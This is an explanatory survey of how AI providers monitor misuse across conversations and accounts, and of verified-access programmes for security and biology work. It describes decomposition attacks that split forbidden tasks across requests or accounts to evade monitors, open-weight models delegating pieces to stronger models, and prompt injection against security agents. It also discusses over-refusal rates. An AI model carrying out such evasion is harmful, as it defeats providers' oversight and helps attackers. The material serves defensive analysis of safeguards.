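The smallest history useful to a monitor is one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on transcripts of agents doing harmful tasks that a user had split into parts. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor that read only the current message caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks, and one that read the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%.

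However, these monitors were bad at judging when a task became harmful. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. Monitors that judged the agent's actions met this standard in only 33% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the other alarms came too early, often during preparation that caused no harm. One model generated all the transcripts, so results may differ for real conversations.

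Extending the history to a whole account raises the question of what to keep. Isak and Dressman argue against reducing a user's history to a single harm score. Most of the history is harmless and dilutes the score, and the system has to decide what to discard before it knows which pieces matter. Their design keeps an inventory instead:

1. Experts list the components of known harmful projects, such as a form that collects passwords.
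2. After each conversation, software records which components the user obtained, based on the model's answers and the results of its tool calls.
3. It adds any new components to the account's inventory and never removes them.
4. It flags the account when the inventory contains a set share of the components of any one project.

Repeated or harmless conversations add nothing to the inventory, and a reviewer can see exactly why the software flagged an account. But the design covers only projects the experts thought of. Since nothing leaves the inventory, a web developer who builds login pages and email tools for years could also end up with most of the components of a phishing kit.

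### Looking across accounts

In 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers had used its coding tool against about thirty targets by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to make such connections as requests arrive. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group accumulates enough suspicion, a language model reads its most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

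In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% of attacks and refused something in 2.72% of harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary one 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it, so some attackers may have received most of what they wanted before the refusal.

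A false-positive rate of 1.47% is high for a public service, since it would mean wrongly flagging 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks probably also make up far less than 1% of real traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported far fewer false alarms with a system that needs no information about users. The system stores a numerical representation of every request and blocks a new one if it seems to share a harmful purpose with an earlier one. It blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks. It blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests, compared with more than 10% for a monitor with a fixed window of recent requests.

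A processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about six million of these requests, which is only 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second. Merging similar entries cut the number stored to a quarter with little loss of accuracy, but a busy provider would still have to keep adding storage or delete old requests.

### Who will combine the answers?

Four months later, Bowen Sun and a partly different team published a much harder test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It used 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies tested reliably stopped attacks while staying within both limits. The tested version of *TwinGate* stopped no attacks at its chosen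 setting.

The monitors mostly detected subject matter. Five of eight scoring methods separated requests for the relevant pieces from ordinary traffic almost perfectly, but they performed close to chance at separating attackers from harmless users who wanted the same pieces. Brown's simulated background of ordinary coding and web tasks included no harmless requests for the same pieces, which may explain much of the difference between the results.

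Sun and colleagues prove that a more intelligent monitor would not solve this problem. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a forbidden answer. The accounts could belong either to three strangers or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. If the provider receives identical data in both cases, any monitor must treat them identically.

They also calculate the price of blocking under this uncertainty. For each harmful task, find the necessary piece that the fewest harmless users request, and count those harmless requests. Let D be the total over all tasks, and B the number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block. If attackers get one attempt and look just like other users, the lowest achievable success rate on the worst-protected task is

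1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D.

In their data, D was 1,998, so preventing every task would require blocking 17.5% of the matching requests. If at most 1% could be blocked, at least about 94% of tasks would still succeed.

The next table shows how results in the main test depended on what the defence could know.

| Defence | Harmful tasks completed | Matching harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
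| None | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact record of pieces, shared by all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact record for each account, when attackers use new accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Keeping a separate record for each account misses a person who uses several accounts, while a shared record treats unrelated users as if they were working together. Monitoring worked better when few harmless users wanted the same pieces. With one matching harmless request for each harmful one, one monitor reduced attackers' success rate to about 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% when they had five attempts.

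Recognising returning customers also helps. If harmless users keep the same accounts and attackers arrive with new ones, a provider can stop every first attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of matching requests. However, attacks succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The policy also burdens new customers, who have no history to show that they are harmless.

### What a stored history costs ordinary users

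A filter that checks each exchange separately can delete it afterwards, but a monitor that checks whether permitted answers add up to a forbidden one has to keep some data from earlier exchanges. Pramod and colleagues call such a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". *TwinGate* works without names or addresses, but its designers acknowledge that keeping data from requests indefinitely conflicts with privacy principles. In the design by Brown and colleagues, the monitor can also use one person's conversation as evidence when deciding on a stranger's request. A short retention period reduces these problems, but it also lets projects spread over a longer time go unnoticed.

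Brown and colleagues found almost no extra delay for about 99% of traffic, because the language model reviews only a few requests.

Suspicion falls most heavily on people whose ordinary work involves many pieces of sensitive information, such as security testers, toxicologists and journalists who investigate fraud. Their histories may contain everything a harmful project needs. Monitors can also flag requests that were refused. Pramod and colleagues found that, with most models, monitors judging an agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A provider that automatically suspends flagged accounts would therefore suspend some users whose requests it had refused.

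### Other accounts, other providers and open models

Even a perfect history includes only the requests that one provider can link to the same person. Sun and colleagues list remedies that add information or make repeated attempts harder or more expensive, such as reliable links between accounts, payment and limits on attempts. All of them make the service harder to use for some honest people, and none reveals what the same person asked another company. Providers could pool their records, but then competitors could see what a user asked each company.

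Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further limit what monitoring can detect because no provider receives a record of their use. They can also do the planning. Brown and colleagues found that an open-weight model solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could delegate parts to a stronger model that never received the whole task. The stronger model's provider would have had no record of the overall plan, however long it kept its logs.

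A provider can still block a forbidden task by refusing a piece that the task requires and that no other source supplies. This works no matter how many accounts the person has, but it also denies that piece to everyone else who needs it.

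## What does it add to know who the user is?

If a provider can find out which users have a good reason to want dangerous knowledge, it does not have to deny that knowledge to everyone. A security engineer may need an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in other software, to prove that her employer has to repair a server. A thief who wants the data on that server needs the same program. This is the dual-use problem, in which one output can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, so no one can tell from the text alone whether the model should provide it.

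*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer would need the answer, and so would someone who wanted to alter the virus to escape the antibodies. A filter can look for signs of the user's purpose in the conversation, but anybody can claim to be developing a vaccine.

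Under verified access, what a model will provide depends on checked facts about the user. Glukhov and colleagues defined a filter with one permitted set P for everybody, whereas verified access gives each user u a separate set. If c(x) is the subject category of an output x, and V(u) is the set of categories open to u, the filter passes x when c(x) is in V(u).

Looking up V(u) in a database is quick and exact. Working out c(x) still takes a classifier that makes mistakes, but the classifier only has to recognise a subject, which software does fairly well, as the tests by Sun and colleagues showed. A check on the person now addresses intent, and it requires evidence that is harder to invent than a sentence in a prompt.

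### Using a model without having a copy

The idea comes from structured access, which Shevlane describes in *Structured Access* (2022) as an alternative to publishing a model. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it under rules that permit some uses and not others.

Shevlane argues that withholding some information about a model is a poor way to control its use, because people who know enough to use it for good usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produced its text, because the text was often offensive. Users could get no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them all of it, including the offensive text.

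A developer that keeps the model can choose its users, set quotas, watch how people use the model, and withdraw access. If it doesn't want anyone to use the model for medical diagnosis, for example, it can turn away people who plan to do so instead of removing medical text from the training data. In an early case, OpenAI approved users of GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, and sorted their proposed applications into those it considered generally safe, those it banned, and those it would judge individually. None of this works if users can copy or retrain the model, because they can then remove the rules.

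### Sorting outputs and checking people

Wybitul turns this general idea into a filter that refuses dual-use requests by default and opens particular subjects to people who pass a check:

1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. They split broad topics, such as the handling of a dangerous pathogen, into components, and judge how often each component serves harmless and harmful purposes.
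2. The provider chooses a check for each category, using existing identity services and professional certificates where it can.
3. While the model answers, software assigns the output to a category.
4. The software looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category. If not, it refuses and names the check the user needs. When the classification is uncertain, it can let the model finish, log the exchange and send the answer for review before the user sees it.

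In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check has a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. It reveals little about what the user intends, but it leaves a record for investigators, which may deter some people. A certificate is stronger evidence, because an authority has already trusted its holder with dangerous materials.

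The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the ingredients of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, which gives some support to the first step. Wybitul concedes that some harmful projects may consist entirely of pieces that people also need for harmless work. In that case, everyone in the field would have to pass the check.

The provider could do the sorting by training a separate model for each level of access, so that the public model lacks the restricted knowledge and no prompt can extract it. Wybitul considers this impractical because a provider might need dozens of models. A classifier like Anthropic's would be easier to add, but someone might get past it. Wybitul also suggests a system, not yet built, that would store the knowledge of each restricted subject in its own small module inside the model. Software would check the user's credentials whenever a module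 became active, and anyone who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it.

### Both kinds of mistake

Verification affects both over-refusals, which deny an answer to someone with a legitimate use for it, and under-refusals, which give an answer to someone who will misuse it. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people want an answer and 10 of them intend harm. Suppose also that 80% of the honest people complete the check and pass it, and that one of the 10 who intend harm gets through.

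| Policy | Honest people who get the answer | People intending harm who get it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 99,990 | 10 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer verified users | 79,992 | 1 |

If the provider currently refuses everyone, verification helps 79,992 people. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, because users who decline the check are no worse off than before, and argues that safety need not suffer if the check deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But any adversary who passes gets an answer the provider would previously have refused. Whether that matters depends on the damage one person could do with the answer, which is much greater for a pathogen than for most software flaws.

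If the provider currently answers everyone, verification stops nine of the ten but turns away 19,998 honest people. It also makes composition harder, because someone collecting the pieces of a forbidden answer needs credentials to get them.

Wybitul estimates from a dataset of a million conversations with Claude that even a crude system that demanded verification for every request about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. The estimate relies on keywords in topic names, and some of these, such as "neuro", also match topics unrelated to pathogens. On the other hand, the data come from free accounts and one inexpensive subscription, not from companies and laboratories, where specialists probably ask more questions about pathogens.

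Wybitul compares the 0.85% with the roughly 0.5% of requests that Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly refused. The 0.85% looks large next to the 0.05% that Anthropic's newer system refuses. But a user has to pass a check only once, whereas a refusal recurs each time someone makes the request.

### Programmes for security work

Security was the first field in which providers offered user verification on a large scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses them.

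OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. The table summarises the levels of access in each, based on OpenAI's description of Daybreak and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or organisation, intended use | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs |
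| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Organisation, intended use, security skills | Advanced testing and research into flaws |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID or business registration, description of work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of past security work, background checks on staff | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits |
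| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review with the US government, authority to test such systems | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks individual members' government IDs and runs the kind of identity check that banks use for new customers. Members must then sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to take over an account.

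Passing a check can make little difference to how many requests a model completes for a user. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports what share of advanced security requests the company's models completed in an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards. Daybreak Blue removed the filters around the model but raised the figure only to 2.0%, because the model's own training still made it refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and open only to Daybreak Red members, completed 95.0%. The test consisted of advanced requests, so Blue may help more with ordinary defensive work.

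Software can apply an external filter to one user and not another, but refusals learned in training are harder to switch off for selected users. OpenAI has therefore adopted a coarse version of the separate models that Wybitul considered impractical. This version lacks the main advantage of separate models, because the public model still has much of the restricted ability. On one of OpenAI's tests of writing exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit on the number of steps. OpenAI still relies on refusals and filters to keep that ability from unverified users.

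Access rules are strictest for the newest models. As of late November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a further approval. Approved users still have to turn on the reduced refusals.

Some restrictions apply to everyone. For users at every level, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, and any request that states a malicious purpose. Its safeguards in other fields also remain, so a verified security tester gets no extra help with biology. OpenAI's members may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

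Both companies continue to monitor verified users. Anthropic requires these users to accept data retention, and by default people review exchanges that its software flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention can avoid this.

Anthropic also combines verification with restrictions on output. A verified company needs separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. It can apply to offer a security service whose customers receive only finished work that its staff have reviewed, or a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts, which would let people it hasn't verified use the model directly.

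### Programmes for biology

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

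OpenAI has a separate family of models for biologists, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. To qualify, an organisation had to work on improving human health, do legitimate research, and have strong security and internal controls.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery level for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and a Research level for more advanced biology, which requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, so the more thorough check on an organisation partly replaces monitoring what it does.

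### Restrictions by nationality

Governments can also decide who may use a model, for reasons unrelated to a user's work. Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, reports that the United States has lifted export controls that had required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

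Nationality is easy to check, but a provider can infer very little about intent from it. A rule that admits only Americans excludes a hospital's security team in Canada and admits an American criminal.

### How well do the checks work?

The clearest published figures are for how many people have been admitted. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to expand its security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). In its programme description, Anthropic gives no total but says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand.

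These figures show that a provider can check users on this scale. Neither the figures nor the companies' descriptions of their security programmes show how many honest applicants failed or how many dishonest ones passed.

There is some evidence that verification goes wrong. OpenAI apologised for a technical fault in its verification of individuals and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. Their owners had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI doesn't state how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in people who didn't qualify.

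Applicants who fail verification may not find out why. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps those who can supply better evidence but also gives dishonest applicants another attempt.

A check is also no longer useful if the person who passed it sells or loses the account. OpenAI bans members from sharing or selling access. Anthropic requires organisations to replace the keys that let software use their accounts at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys even at its lowest level. In May 2025, when Anthropic was exempting some manually vetted users from its classifiers, it was already paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. These precautions don't show how often accounts are stolen or resold,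 and the two companies' programme descriptions give no figures.

People try to hide who and where they are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked them without knowing whether they intended to make a weapon. The article doesn't state that they had passed an identity check, so it is evidence that location checks are weak. It also suggests that intent can remain unclear even after an investigation.

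### Privacy

Verification links a real name to the questions a person asks. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, the system turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the ID.

An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. In *Identity verification*, Anthropic promises that its partners may use the data only for verification and preventing fraud. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page doesn't specify when Persona will delete the data. The chat service Discord also chose Persona, for age checks, in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

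Wybitul recommends privacy-preserving tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying patterns in how people use Claude. But such tools can't fully replace individual records, because an identity check deters misuse only if an investigator can trace a request to the person who made it. Anyone who stole those records would learn a lot about a journalist's sources or a company's unrepaired flaws.

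### Who gets left out

Large institutions can meet the requirements more easily. An independent researcher, however skilled, can't apply for Daybreak Red, Red Team Access or GPT-Rosalind. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm may need only one recognised accreditation. A small firm without one has to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work.

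OpenAI has tried to reduce this advantage by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for water companies, local governments, small banks and other defenders with few resources. The subsidies make access cheaper, but applicants still need approval.

Access also varies by country. Daybreak isn't available in every region. GPT-Rosalind started in the United States, and *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in June. Its plan for academic laboratories still accepts only US universities. In October 2026, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. An honest applicant can do nothing about the risk of compulsion if that risk comes from the law of the country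 where the applicant works.

The companies also disagree about which institutions deserve trust. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might repurpose the capabilities. OpenAI includes defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that such schemes give developers too much power, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Publishing a model lets anyone use it without giving others a say in how. The US government's role in reviewing Anthropic's highest level is a small step towards what Shevlane suggested, although applicants in other countries didn't elect that government.

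Verifying users imposes these burdens and may give only temporary protection. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to remain with a few American laboratories for long. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, attackers can use it without showing anyone an ID, while verified users of commercial models still have to show theirs.

### Trusted users who do harm

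A check covers a person's past, and people with excellent credentials sometimes do serious harm. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial. A biosafety certificate would have given a scientist in that position access to Wybitul's highest category.

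Verified access can make misuse worse, since it gives the most dangerous help to the people best able to use it. Limits on the number of users, narrow categories and continued monitoring reduce the possible damage. A provider that removed all its filters for verified users would have nothing left to stop the few who misuse their access.

Even an honest user can lose control of the agent. Security teams ask agents to examine malware and suspicious messages, in which attackers may have put prompt injections. If the agent follows one, it will refuse less than an ordinary model would. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, and advises members to run them in isolated environments and review actions that need special permission. An identity check covers only the person who opened the account, so the provider or the user still has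 to restrict what the agent's tools can do.
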